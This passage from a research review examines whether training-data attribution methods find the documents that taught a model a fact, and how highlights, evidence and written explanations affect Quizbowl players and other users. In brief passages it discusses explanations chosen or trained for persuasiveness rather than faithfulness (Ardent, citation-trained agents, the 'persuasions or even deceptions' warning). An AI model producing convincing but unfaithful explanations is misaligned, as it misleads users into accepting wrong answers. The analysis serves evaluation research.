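The researchers' correction uses the log-odds gradient and scores each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with distractors, the gradient product had a recall of 0.01. Averaging the top ten tokens alone raised it to 0.30, changing the loss to log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

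The correction added 35 (TrackStar) to 72 (gradient product) percentage points for the six methods to which both of its parts applied, averaged over all three settings and all dataset sizes. It doesn't repair standard TRAK, which has no token scores because it compresses the gradient of the whole document. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK's recall stayed at 0.07. On the sorting rules, the corrected EK-FAC averaged 0.55, and no other method exceeded 0.35.

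These results are good evidence that the usual scores discard useful information, but the correction may not work as well on a chatbot. The test answers were only one token long. The best number of top tokens also varied between tasks, and a developer with real data has no known answers to use in choosing it. In the models that the researchers checked, fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to between 20% and 34%.

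A distractor that repeats the wording of the question and ends in "v2" might make the model more likely to answer "v2". If so, a method that ranks it highly could be faithful to the model even though the benchmark counts the ranking as an error. Models trained without distractors were at least as accurate, so the distractors weren't necessary for the right answer, but some of them may still have affected the models trained with them.

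### Removing every document that states the fact

Yu and colleagues also tested their correction on FTRACE by retraining, which measures effects on the model directly. They chose 50 facts that mT5-small, an older model with 300 million parameters, had learned during fine-tuning. The benchmark lists 11,522 training examples that state these facts. For each method, they used its ranking to choose the same number of examples to remove, retrained the model from its pretrained state, and compared it with models retrained on all the data.

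| Examples removed | Share of fact-stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All that state the facts | 100% | 9 |
| BM25's choice | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK, standard | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| Gradient product, standard | 8% | 7 |
| Gradient product, log-odds and top tokens | 18% | 23 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top tokens | 28% | 46 |

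The models retrained on all the data answered 86% of the 50 facts on average. Removing every example listed as stating the facts lowered this by only 9 points, give or take 3. Removing the examples that the corrected EK-FAC selected caused a drop five times as large, though they included just over a quarter of the examples listed as stating the facts. *TRAK* (2023) had reported the same pattern for its own method and BM25.

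Removing the examples that the corrected EK-FAC chose also lowered accuracy by about 14 points on other facts of the same kinds as the 50 chosen ones, but hardly changed it on facts of different kinds. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of the highest-ranked examples taught the model what sort of answer fits a relation. Accuracy fell about three times as much on the 50 chosen facts themselves, so the method also found examples with a more specific effect.

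Three things might explain why the model could still give a fact after the examples stating it were removed. The model might already have known something about the fact, since the selection only required the pretrained model's first choice to be wrong. The list of those examples might have been incomplete, or the model might have made a good guess from related facts. The first explanation doesn't apply to a model trained from scratch.

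### Training from scratch without the facts

Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of text. For each property they studied, they trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that showed the property. They then checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences for questions that only the first model got right.

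Four of the properties were points of English grammar, and removing the relevant sentences often lowered accuracy on them substantially. For words such as "any" and "anymore", which normally need a negative context, the largest model's accuracy was 86% with the full data and 54% without the relevant sentences, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Facts were different. The researchers used a multiple-choice benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, with about 32 possible answers per question. Only 601 of these relations had both entities mentioned together at least ten times in their general collection of text, so they trained another model on Wikipedia, where 3,221 did. For the filtered models, they removed every sentence that named both entities, as well as sentences that named just one, unless that entity was very common.

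| Training data | Facts with enough mentions | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after filtering | Facts only the full model knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General collection | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 |

The full Wikipedia model gave the right answer for about 660 of the 3,221 facts, and filtering removed 261 of those correct answers. By this count, the filtered model still got about three fifths of them right. It also got some questions right that the full model got wrong. The researchers suggest that without "Warsaw" in the training data, for example, the model no longer tended to give it as the capital of other countries, and could answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic.

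The model may have guessed the surviving facts, inferred them from related facts, or learned them from sentences that the filter missed because they used an unfamiliar name. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it shows that a model can answer correctly even after its developers have tried hard to remove every sentence containing the answer.

The removed sentences, as a group, were the reason only the full model got certain facts right. But for those facts, at most 35% of the top ten results in the general collection mentioned both entities, and at most 26% in Wikipedia. This ranking compared each result's influence on the right answer with its influence on a wrong one. For facts, ranking by influence on the right answer alone gave fairly similar results, which matters because a real interface has no list of wrong answers to compare.

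Sindlinger and colleagues also examined the sentences that K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, retrieved from Wikipedia. About 66% of the top ten sentences contained only one of the two entities, and 19% contained both. Around 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these fragments also contained a correct entity. The researchers attribute the fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. In CATT, short distractors gained a similar advantage from averaging.

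Some of these apparent failures may be faithful explanations. The filter removed many sentences that named just one entity, and the test counts such a sentence as a miss even if it helped the model learn the fact. A model might learn that an answer is likely because its name is common or often appears in a certain kind of sentence. BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts when the ranking compared right and wrong answers, but it improved substantially when the ranking used only the right answer.

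The grammar results show indirect evidence more clearly. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help the model with "the boy hurt himself", even though it contains no reflexive pronoun. K-FAC's top results were often indirect evidence of this kind. However, the researchers trained each model only once, and their largest models are tiny by current standards, so the exact proportions may not hold for a modern chatbot.

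### Stating a fact and teaching it

A document that states a fact may not have taught the model that fact, and retraining without that one document can't determine whether it did. In the earlier example of a model trained on forty questions about Thoreau, each question contributed to what the model learned, although none was necessary. A low influence score for one of them can therefore be accurate and still mislead readers into thinking that the question didn't contribute.

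In CATT, Yu and colleagues know that the documents about a function taught the model the function's value, because the value appears with that function nowhere else. For a real fact, thousands of other sentences may have helped teach the model, along with those that state the fact. Both retraining studies found, using different models and methods, that removing the sentences that state a fact often doesn't change the answer.

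A page that states the answer can help the user even if the model never read it, as with the astronomy page on the moon's diameter. But a search for pages that match a wrong answer may find one with the same mistake. Finding several matching pages doesn't help much either, since many may have copied the error from the same place.

A document that did teach the model an answer may be worse evidence for that answer than one that didn't. In DATE-LM, training examples that said an Italian cheese came from Canada caused false answers. If a user asked where the cheese came from, a perfectly faithful method could retrieve one of these altered examples, which would appear to confirm the error. A developer could use the example to correct the training data, but the user would need an independent source to check the answer.

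A user can learn little from an influential training example that doesn't state the answer, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." It is also weak evidence that the model was guessing, and so a poor reason to reject the answer. The examples that the corrected EK-FAC chose on FTRACE had a large effect on facts that the model had answered correctly, even though most of the examples stating those facts were not chosen.

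An interface can distinguish these claims by labelling a page "supports this answer" or "may have influenced this answer". The user can check the first label by reading the page, but the second relies on an estimate that the developer has almost certainly not tested for that answer.

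## What the explanations did for Quizbowl players

Shi Feng and Jordan Boyd-Graber tested highlights and training examples on Quizbowl players in 2019 and again in 2022. The explanations were exact in the first study because it used the word-matching guesser, but only approximate in the second because it used a neural guesser. The tournaments that Gor and colleagues described in 2026 used free-text explanations written by language models.

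### Eight displays for an exact guesser

For the 2019 study, Feng and Boyd-Graber collected 160 questions that the Quizbowl community had never seen. They recruited 40 experts through an online forum and 40 novices through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The interface could show the guesser's ten best answers with their scores, highlights in the question, and "evidence", meaning snippets of the best-matching training documents. Each of these was either on or off, which made eight combinations, including one with no help. The researchers chose the combination for each question at random, with more weight on those the player had seen least, so that they could compare each player's results with and without a given display.

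The scores in the list were raw measures of how well the documents matched, not probabilities. In one example, the Congo River scored 0.1987 and the second-place Zambezi scored 0.1121. A wide gap like this usually meant that the guesser's first choice was well supported.

Experts competed against each other, and two opponents could see different displays on the same question. Novices played alone. After dropping players with very few answers, the researchers had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. Seven experts answered all 160 questions, while most novices stopped at the required 20.

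A regression separated the effect of the display from the skill of the player and the difficulty of the question. In outline, it estimated the probability of a correct answer as

$$\hat p=b+\beta_{\text{display}}+\beta_{\text{player}}+\beta_{\text{question}}+\gamma\cdot g,$$

where $b$ is the baseline accuracy and $g$ describes the state of the game. For everyone, $g$ included how much of the question had appeared when the player buzzed. For experts, it also included the number of active players and the accuracy of the best one.

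Among the single displays, highlights helped experts most and evidence helped novices most. Experts gained more from seeing highlights and evidence together than the separate effects would predict. Novices got no extra gain from that combination, and guesses combined with evidence helped them less than the sum of the separate effects. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that novices had too much to read. Players have to look away from a question that is still appearing to use the evidence, and experienced players probably know when they can do so safely.

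The novice results are much less certain than the expert ones. The regression had about 200 coefficients, 160 of them for individual questions, and only about three novice answers per coefficient. Each of the eight displays had around 75 novice answers and 248 expert answers. If half the answers are right, the difference in accuracy between two displays has a standard error of about 8 percentage points for novices and 4.5 for experts, before any adjustment for players and questions.

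The regression also holds the moment of the buzz fixed, although the displays changed it. Suppose highlights add 4 points of accuracy at any given moment but lead players to buzz earlier, which lowers their accuracy by 10 points. The coefficient for highlights would be +4, even though the players' accuracy would fall by 6 points overall. The researchers therefore analysed the timing separately, but a reader can't combine the two analyses into one figure for how much the highlights helped.

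In 2019, the interface apparently didn't show the guesser's answer when highlights appeared alone, since Feng and Boyd-Graber list showing the guess at all times among the changes they made in 2022. If so, the highlights could not have helped experts accept or reject an answer, but may have drawn their attention to the useful clues. The evidence panel, however, showed the guess it supported, so part of its benefit to novices may have come from reading the answer.

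### Novices who buzzed too early

Novices buzzed much later than experts without help but at about the same point with explanations, although they were still less accurate. Highlights had the largest effect on timing for both groups. Both groups gave more correct answers early in the question. Experts did so without buzzing much more aggressively overall, but novices also buzzed too early on wrong guesses. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, while experts could ignore its bad suggestions.

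An early buzz can be a sensible risk. Under the scoring rules, a player who is right with probability $p$ expects to score

$$10p-5(1-p)=15p-5,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ exceeds one third. In a match, waiting also gives an opponent time to answer. But the novices had no opponent, so waiting for another clue would not have cost them any points. Some may have wanted to finish the paid task quickly. Even so, it is a bad sign that they took a risk that could not improve their score, and that they took it more often with explanations on the screen.

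The explanations were faithful, so unfaithfulness can't be the cause. When the guesser matched a question to the wrong document, the display accurately showed which words had matched. A novice who doesn't know the subject has trouble telling such a match from a good one.

### The Copernicus question

Eight of the twelve experts who answered one question gave the correct answer, "Civil Disobedience." Three of them did so before the halfway point, and all three had seen the evidence. The earliest correct answer from an expert who had not seen it came after 72% of the question.

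On another question, correct evidence did not convince the players. The question described a man whose book first appeared with a preface by Andreas Osiander titled "Ad Lectorem". The guesser correctly answered Copernicus. Its evidence included the statement that the "Ad Lectorem" preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". The interface marked "book", "preface" and "Ad Lectorem" in both the question and the evidence. Three experts who saw this rejected the guess and gave other answers before half of the question had appeared.

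The evidence and the question agree, because if Osiander wrote the preface, Copernicus didn't. Feng and Boyd-Graber blame the different wording, especially the "not", which is irrelevant to the answer but looks like a denial to someone reading quickly. A player had to work out that "him" meant Copernicus and that the question described a preface by someone else, while new words kept appearing.

More accurate highlights would not have solved this, because the guesser really had matched the marked words and had no representation of who wrote what. A sentence that named Osiander as the author of the preface might have been better evidence, even if the guesser's formula gave it a lower score. A developer who chose that sentence for its clarity would make the explanation more useful but somewhat less faithful to the guesser.

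The researchers acknowledge other limits of the study. Evidence always appeared below the question, so players may have looked at it less than at the highlights. Players had no practice questions, and the display changed from one question to the next. Because the researchers assigned the displays at random, the results can show the effect of putting an explanation on the screen. Measuring how much a player used it would have required something like an eye tracker.

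### Approximate explanations and a program that chooses among them

In 2022, Feng and Boyd-Graber proposed that if experts and novices need different explanations, a program could learn which ones to show each player. They called this selective explanation.

The guesser came from Rodriguez and colleagues. It runs the clues through BERT and averages the resulting word vectors to represent the question. Its accuracy was about the same as the experts'. The player always saw its current best guess, and the interface could add four kinds of explanation:

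- **Alternatives:** the top five guesses, with confidence scores.
- **Evidence:** the four training examples whose vectors were most similar to the question's by cosine.
- **Highlights:** question words with a normalized HotFlip score above 0.15. The interface could also mark the same words in the evidence.
- **Autopilot:** advice on whether to buzz. The guess turned red if its normalized confidence was more than 0.05 above that of the runner-up, and grey otherwise.

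The interface can highlight words in evidence only when it shows that evidence, so highlights and evidence could appear in five combinations. Alternatives and Autopilot could each be on or off, which gave $5\times2\times2=20$ configurations.

The marked words in the evidence looked much the same in 2022 as in 2019, but the program found them in the opposite order. In 2019, it started with the words that matched the document, then marked them in the question. In 2022, it scored the question's words with HotFlip, retrieved examples by a separate calculation, and searched those examples for the high-scoring words. So a word marked in both places in 2022 doesn't show that the guesser used it to connect the two texts. A player who had learned to read the 2019 display could not have noticed the difference.

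### The expected-wins score

The researchers needed a measure that rewarded both speed and accuracy. Expected wins gives each correct answer a weight that depends on how much of the question has appeared:

$$\text{EW}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}} w(t_i),$$

where $t_i$ is the share of question $i$ that the player had seen. A correct answer halfway through is worth 0.3, and one at the end is worth only 0.05. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated the weights from records of earlier games, so that answering sooner adds about as much to the score as it adds to the chance of beating an opponent.

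As Feng and Boyd-Graber describe it, the score has no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a player has a 20% chance of being right halfway through and is sure to know the answer at the end. Buzzing halfway is worth $0.2\times0.3=0.06$ expected wins, slightly more than the 0.05 for waiting. Under the game's rules, the same buzz loses two points on average, while waiting loses none. The score could therefore favour the kind of early buzzing that Feng and Boyd-Graber had criticized in the 2019 novices.

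### How the selector learns

At the start of each question, a program called the selector picks one of the twenty configurations. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The selector has to try configurations other than the one with the best results so far, because another may be better, but players often get poor help if it keeps experimenting.

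The selector used an algorithm called LinUCB. In its usual form, the algorithm describes each configuration $c$ in the current situation by a vector of features $x_c$, and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\hat\theta\cdot x_c+\alpha\sqrt{x_c^\top A^{-1}x_c}.$$

The first term is the predicted reward, here the expected wins on the question, based on weights $\hat\theta$ learned from earlier rounds. The second term is a bonus for situations unlike those the algorithm has already tried. The matrix $A$ records the situations tried, and $\alpha$ scales the bonus. For example, the selector would choose a less familiar configuration with a predicted reward of 0.10 and a bonus of 0.08 over a familiar one with a predicted reward of 0.12 and a bonus of 0.02. After a few disappointing results, the less familiar one's bonus shrinks and the selector goes back to the familiar one.

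The features covered the guesser's confidence and how it was changing, the amount of highlighting, BERT's representation of the question, and the player's record so far, including accuracy, average buzzing position and average expected wins. Sharing information through features was necessary because 60 questions allow only three trials of each configuration per player, and 144 allow about seven.

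None of the selector's features measured whether a highlight or a training example was faithful. They included how much of the question was highlighted and the length of the longest highlighted stretch, but not whether the highlighted words had affected the guess.

### Results under the six conditions

Twenty Mechanical Turk workers each answered 60 questions alone. Twenty experts played a live tournament with 144 new questions, in three rooms grouped by skill. After each round, the best fifth of each room moved up and the worst fifth moved down. The table shows the average total of expected wins under each condition.

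| Condition | What the player saw besides the guess | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Far below AI-only | Not tested |
| Everything | All explanations | Slightly below Selective | Below Selective |
| Random | A random configuration for each question | Below Selective | Below Selective |
| Autopilot | Only the advice on when to buzz | Below AI-only | Below AI-only |
| Selective | The selector's choice | About equal to AI-only | Highest, above AI-only |
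| AI-only | No human player | About equal to Selective | Below Selective |

Among the conditions with a human player, Selective explanation had the highest score for both experts and crowdworkers. Only the experts did better than the AI alone. Explanations greatly improved the crowdworkers' scores, but Autopilot scored about the same by deciding when to buzz without a human player.

In the Autopilot condition, players who followed the advice exactly should have matched the AI-only score, but both groups fell short. Feng and Boyd-Graber take this to suggest that players in the other conditions weren't blindly following the AI either. This is fairly weak evidence, because a player who obeys a red signal still needs time to notice it and press the button, and the score falls with every word.

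The comparison with Selective is also less certain than it looks from the ranking. If players were split evenly, there would be four crowdworkers in each of the five conditions with a human player, and five experts in each of four conditions. If experts' totals vary with a standard deviation of 10, the difference between two groups of five has a standard error of $10\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 6.3. The highest expert totals were below 70, so one or two unusually strong players could change the order of the conditions. The researchers report group averages but no tests of whether the differences could be due to chance.

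They also note that the gap between Selective and Everything grew as the selector collected more data. But their graphs show running totals, so a constant advantage of 0.05 per question would produce a gap of 1 after 20 questions and 7.2 after 144, even if the selector had learned nothing. If it were learning, the gap would widen at an increasing rate.

The missing expert baseline matters more. Feng and Boyd-Graber had promised the experts an interface with explanations, so they left out the None condition and argued that the 2019 study had already covered it. But the 2019 baseline seems to have hidden the guess along with the explanations, and it used a different guesser. So we can't tell from the 2022 experiment whether explanations helped experts beyond the benefit of seeing the guess. Crowdworkers did have a None condition, and the benefit for them was large.

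### What the selector showed

By the end of the expert tournament, the selector had chosen question highlights most often, then evidence, then alternatives, rather than settling on showing everything. Feng and Boyd-Graber note that this order matches their 2019 ranking, although the selector had learned only from the players' scores. For roughly the first 60 questions, it chose alternatives most often, perhaps because a list of answers is easy to understand without practice.

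The crowdworkers stopped at 60 questions, so their selectors had little time to get past this early stage. That may be one reason why selective explanation worked only slightly better for the crowdworkers than showing all the explanations.

The two studies differ in their players, questions and guessers, and neither directly compares approximate highlights with exact ones, so their matching rankings don't show that the two kinds work equally well. A simpler explanation for the match is that highlights are quick to read in a timed game, because they appear on words the player is already reading. They would be just as quick to read if they marked the wrong words. Neither study tested randomly marked words, which would have shown how much of the benefit depended on the scores.

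Feng and Boyd-Graber recognized this problem in a preprint of their 2022 paper. They warn that nobody can tell whether the information in these explanations is reliable, and that the explanations could equally be called "persuasions or even deceptions". They therefore claim only that the explanations can be useful. The published version omits this warning.

### What good selection can and cannot repair

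A selector can fix problems with how much help a player gets and what form it takes. It can hide the evidence from a player who doesn't have time to read it, or show a list of alternatives to one who finds highlights confusing. It can also learn that a display tends to work poorly in a recognizable situation, such as when the guesser's confidence keeps changing.

The selector can't correct the displays themselves. If HotFlip gives a decisive clue a score of zero, the selector can only show highlights that omit the clue or show none. It also chooses only once, at the start of each question, so it can't remove a highlight that becomes misleading after the third sentence. All four explanations come from the same guesser, so when the guess is wrong, there may be no good one to choose. The highlights mark words that favour the wrong answer, and Autopilot may turn it red.

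The reward creates a different problem. Ignore timing for a moment, and let $p$ be the chance that the guess is right. A player accepts right guesses at a rate $a_R$ and wrong ones at a rate $a_W$, and after rejecting a guess is right with probability $h$. The player's accuracy is then

$$S=p\,a_R+h\,\big(1-p\,a_R-(1-p)\,a_W\big).$$

Two hypothetical displays could explain the answers of a guesser that is right 80% of the time. One makes almost any answer look convincing, and the other helps players tell right answers from wrong ones.

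| Display | Accepts right guesses | Accepts wrong guesses | Accuracy if $h=0.1$ | Accuracy if $h=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 90% | 60% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| Discriminating | 80% | 20% | 67.2% | 83.2% |

The convincing display gives better results for any player with $h$ below 0.5. A selector trained on accuracy would therefore show it to weak players, who would accept three times as many wrong guesses as with the other display. This is still their best way to score, since they rarely know the answer themselves. But a higher score would be little evidence that they had learned when to distrust the guesser, and it would not show what would happen if the guesser became less accurate.

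The reward also doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful. When a training example convinces the player of a right answer, the selector receives the same reward whether or not the example affected the model's guess.

*Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (2023) introduces Ardent, a bandit algorithm that estimates how strongly each explanation pushes a person towards a target action. It observes only the person's final action, not the effect of each explanation. Ardent shows the most persuasive explanations first and continues until the person stops asking for more. This ordering saves time if the target action is right, but if it is wrong, the person sees the most misleading explanation first.

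### Free-text explanations in the 2026 study

The University of Maryland group behind these studies had earlier built programs to compete with people. *Humans and AI Join Forces*, an article from TRAILS, a research institute on trustworthy AI, describes how the group's system QANTA beat the quiz champion Ken Jennings before the researchers turned to cooperation between people and AI.

Gor and colleagues ran one tournament in person and one online, with 23 experienced players in nine teams and 16 AI agents. Participants in an open competition had built the agents from language models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. The agents answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly. Teams drafted two agents at a time, knowing only their nicknames and how they had played so far.

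The agents wrote their own explanations, so these were neither input attribution nor training-example attribution. An explanation that quotes a clue resembles a highlight, since both point to part of the question as the reason for the answer. But an agent can quote any clue after choosing an answer, and the researchers did not test whether the quoted clues had affected the answer.

On bonus questions, the teams' first guesses were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4%. After seeing the AIs' answers, the teams were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% that someone would have reached by always knowing which of the two AIs to believe. In 5.5% of cases, the teams found the right answer when neither they nor the AIs had given it at first.

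This is a good result for cooperation, but it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because every AI answer came with an explanation and a confidence score, and no group saw only the answers. In about half of the cases, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in one, and it then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time.

### Which explanations moved players off wrong answers

Teams gave up a wrong answer 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, the agent Magicarp gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, while the other agent gave a different answer with 80% confidence. After reading both explanations, one player said they trusted the second agent's citation more because it came from the text of the question. The team switched to the second agent's answer, which was correct.

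When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). The overall rate of underreliance was 3.9%, though the sample of 31 was small. When the AIs disagreed with a team that had the right answer, the team gave it up in 8 of 62 cases (12.9%), compared with an overall overreliance rate of 1.7%.

These overall rates make the teams look better at judging the AIs' guesses than they were. The formal definition of underreliance counts only teams that kept their first answer, so it leaves out teams that switched from one wrong answer to another while the right one was on the screen. When players didn't know the answer and had to choose between the AIs' guesses, they picked the right one 83.3% of the time.

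One author also watched the recordings and noted why teams chose their answers. The table covers 307 revised answers for which at least one available answer was right and the team did not simply adopt an answer that both AIs gave.

| Main reason for the choice | Cases | Right |
|---|---|---|
| The players' own knowledge | 231 | 210 (90.9%) |
| An AI's explanation | 30 | 25 (83.3%) |
| No clear reason | 22 | 11 (50.0%) |
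| The AI's reputation | 13 | 9 (69.2%) |
| The AI's confidence score | 11 | 6 (54.5%) |

Explanations did better than confidence scores, which were hardly more reliable than choosing without a reason. With 30 and 11 cases, though, the exact percentages mean little. The count of 30 may also be too low, since an explanation can remind players of a fact they know, and they would then mention the fact rather than the explanation.

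Experience with particular AI agents also helped the players. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. The rounds had different themes, so part of this improvement may reflect differences in the questions rather than the players' experience.

### What players trusted and what predicted a right answer

Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation to find out what made it convincing. A program calculated 49 of them, such as length, readability and the number of words shared with the question. GPT-4o rated the other eight from 1 to 5. For each feature, the researchers fitted one model to predict whether the AI's answer was right and another to predict which of two explanations the players followed. The table shows how often the best-known of these predictions were correct.

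| Feature | Predicting a right answer | Predicting the players' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the question (rated) | 76% | Near chance |
| Cites clues as evidence (rated) | 74% | Among the better predictors |
| Reasons coherently (rated) | 72% | Near chance |
| Contains quotation marks | Weak | 70% |
| Similar in meaning to the question | Weak | 66% |
| Shares words with the question | Weak | 63% |

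The two columns have different baselines. Always predicting that the AI was right would succeed about 59% of the time, while guessing at random which of two explanations the players followed would succeed half the time. So 76% in the first column is about 17 points above its baseline, and 70% in the second is 20 points above.

Players followed features similar to those the 2019 interface highlighted. Looking for shared words made sense with the word-matching guesser, but a language model can repeat the question's words in support of any answer. Overlap is therefore less informative with a language model than with the older guesser, even though a quotation looks equally convincing from either.

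Players may find it hard to follow advice to look for understanding and coherence instead. GPT-4o could probably answer many of the questions itself, and it may have rated an explanation higher on understanding because its own answer matched the conclusion. If so, the 76% partly measures agreement between two language models, which a player can't see by reading one explanation. A person can more easily check whether an explanation cites clues, by looking for them in the question.

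Gor and colleagues recommend that AI systems support their explanations with specific clues. Their study was observational, so it can't show that adding citations would improve decisions. The agents that cited clues may have been the better ones, or may have cited them mainly on easier questions. If developers trained agents to cite clues because players trust citations, wrong answers would come with citations too, and a citation would be a weaker sign that an answer is right.

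The next competition in the series, QANTA 2026, already gives developers a reason to do so. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026), which describes a system built for the competition, reports that the bonus task scores agents on adoption as well as accuracy, calibration and their effect on the team. A human captain makes the final decision.

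## Whether users catch wrong answers

A Quizbowl score depends on a player's speed and knowledge as well as their judgement of the model's guesses. Researchers have to count separately how often people accept the model's right answers and its wrong ones to find out whether an explanation helps people catch wrong answers.

### Counting acceptance

Suppose people who see no explanation accept 70% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Adding an explanation makes every answer look more convincing, and the two rates rise to 80% and 50%. The gap between the rates is still 30 points, so people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they may still make more correct decisions, meaning that they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

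| Model's accuracy | Correct decisions without the explanation | Correct decisions with it | Correct if people accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% | 59% | 30% |

If the model is right with probability $p$ and both acceptance rates rise by $d$, the share of correct decisions changes by

$$p\,d-(1-p)\,d=(2p-1)\,d.$$

An explanation that carries no useful information therefore raises accuracy if the model is right more than half the time, lowers it if the model is right less often than that, and leaves it unchanged if the model is right exactly half the time. Several of the studies below deliberately used a model that was right half the time.

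In the first row, the explanation adds six points, but the team still does not meet the stricter standard because people would do better by accepting every answer. A successful team should also do better than the person alone.

People may also have to find the right answer after rejecting the model's. If they succeed with probability $h$, as in the formula for the two Quizbowl displays, the change becomes $(p-h)\,d$.

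Researchers rarely ask people to accept or reject an answer. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* names one exception, an earlier study by González and colleagues (2021) on open-domain questions. Most studies show people the model's answer, ask for their own, and count how often the two agree. This can exaggerate overreliance, because people may agree with a wrong answer they would have given anyway. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a better procedure, in which people answer first, then see the model's answer and may change their own. Researchers count how often people switch from a wrong answer when the model is right, and how often they keep a right answer when the model is wrong. The bonus questions in the 2026 Quizbowl tournaments followed the same order.

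### Highlights made by people and by programs

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared computed highlights with highlights made by people. The researchers had 40 people answer questions about short SQuAD passages and explain their answers, either in writing or by highlighting the passage. Another 136 people then judged whether answers were right. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, with one type of explanation or none. The researchers told them that a computer had produced everything.

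The computed highlights explained the answers of a BERT question-answering model with about 335 million parameters. One set came from integrated gradients and the other from conservative LRP, which passes the answer's score backwards through the network and divides it among the words. For both methods, the researchers averaged the scores for the start and end of the answer. They marked only the 15 highest-scoring words, because people had marked about 15 on average.

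| What people saw in the passage | Correct judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 | 80.8% |
| No highlights | 95 of 120 | 79.2% |
| Conservative LRP | 87 of 120 | 72.5% |
| Highlights made by people | 92 of 128 | 71.9% |
| Only the answer marked | 86 of 120 | 71.7% |

The differences were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out important ones. With 120 judgements per group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of at least 5.6 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a benefit or harm of ten points. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect effects as small as those in an earlier review.

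Because half the answers were right and half were wrong, highlights that made people equally more likely to accept both kinds would have left accuracy unchanged. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that the highlights had no effect on acceptance. Across all groups, including those with written explanations, people accepted 94.7% of the right answers and 48.0% of the wrong ones. The totals for each type of highlight don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

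One wrong answer shows how a highlight can mislead. The question was what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives it as "Khagan", but the model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". Conservative LRP highlighted "posthumously declared", the words just before the model's answer in the passage. A reader who looked only at the highlight would see a word from the question next to the model's answer and might well accept that answer.

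People rated the human-made highlights 1.2 points more helpful than those from integrated gradients on a five-point scale, and they took longer to judge answers with integrated gradients. Yet the integrated-gradients group made the most correct judgements. Pafla and colleagues suggest that unconvincing highlights made people check the passage more carefully. This is possible, but the group made only two more correct judgements than the group without highlights.

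People who trusted the model more also judged its answers less accurately, with a correlation of −0.38. The study's design probably explains part of this. Half of the eight answers were wrong, so someone who trusted the model and accepted them all would have judged only four correctly. With a more accurate model, the same person might have scored well.

Pafla and colleagues warn of a bias where readers decide which words should matter, then approve of a highlight if it marks those words. The researchers noticed that they had done this themselves when they checked the computed highlights before the study. A highlight can seem plausible in this way whether or not the answer is right.

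An older study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations led people to accept more of a model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. It included multiple-choice reading questions from a law-school admission test, but experts wrote the explanations for those questions. Computed highlights appeared only in the classification tasks. The results on reading questions therefore show how people respond to a well-written argument and are not evidence about input attribution.

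### Written explanations and sources

Two newer studies counted right and wrong answers separately. They tested text written by language models and links to web pages, so they can't show how people would respond to word scores or training examples.

The first study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each. They had help from "Theta", a fictional language model whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers randomly varied whether an answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table gives people's average accuracy across Theta's right and wrong answers.

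| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more likely. Many people would have given it without Theta, so not all of the 78.2% is overreliance. The comparison between rows is still fair, because the researchers assigned the additions to questions at random.

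Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. When people saw both sources and an explanation, their agreement with wrong answers rose most of the way back, to 76.9%. With sources alone, people were slightly more accurate than Theta, which was right half the time.

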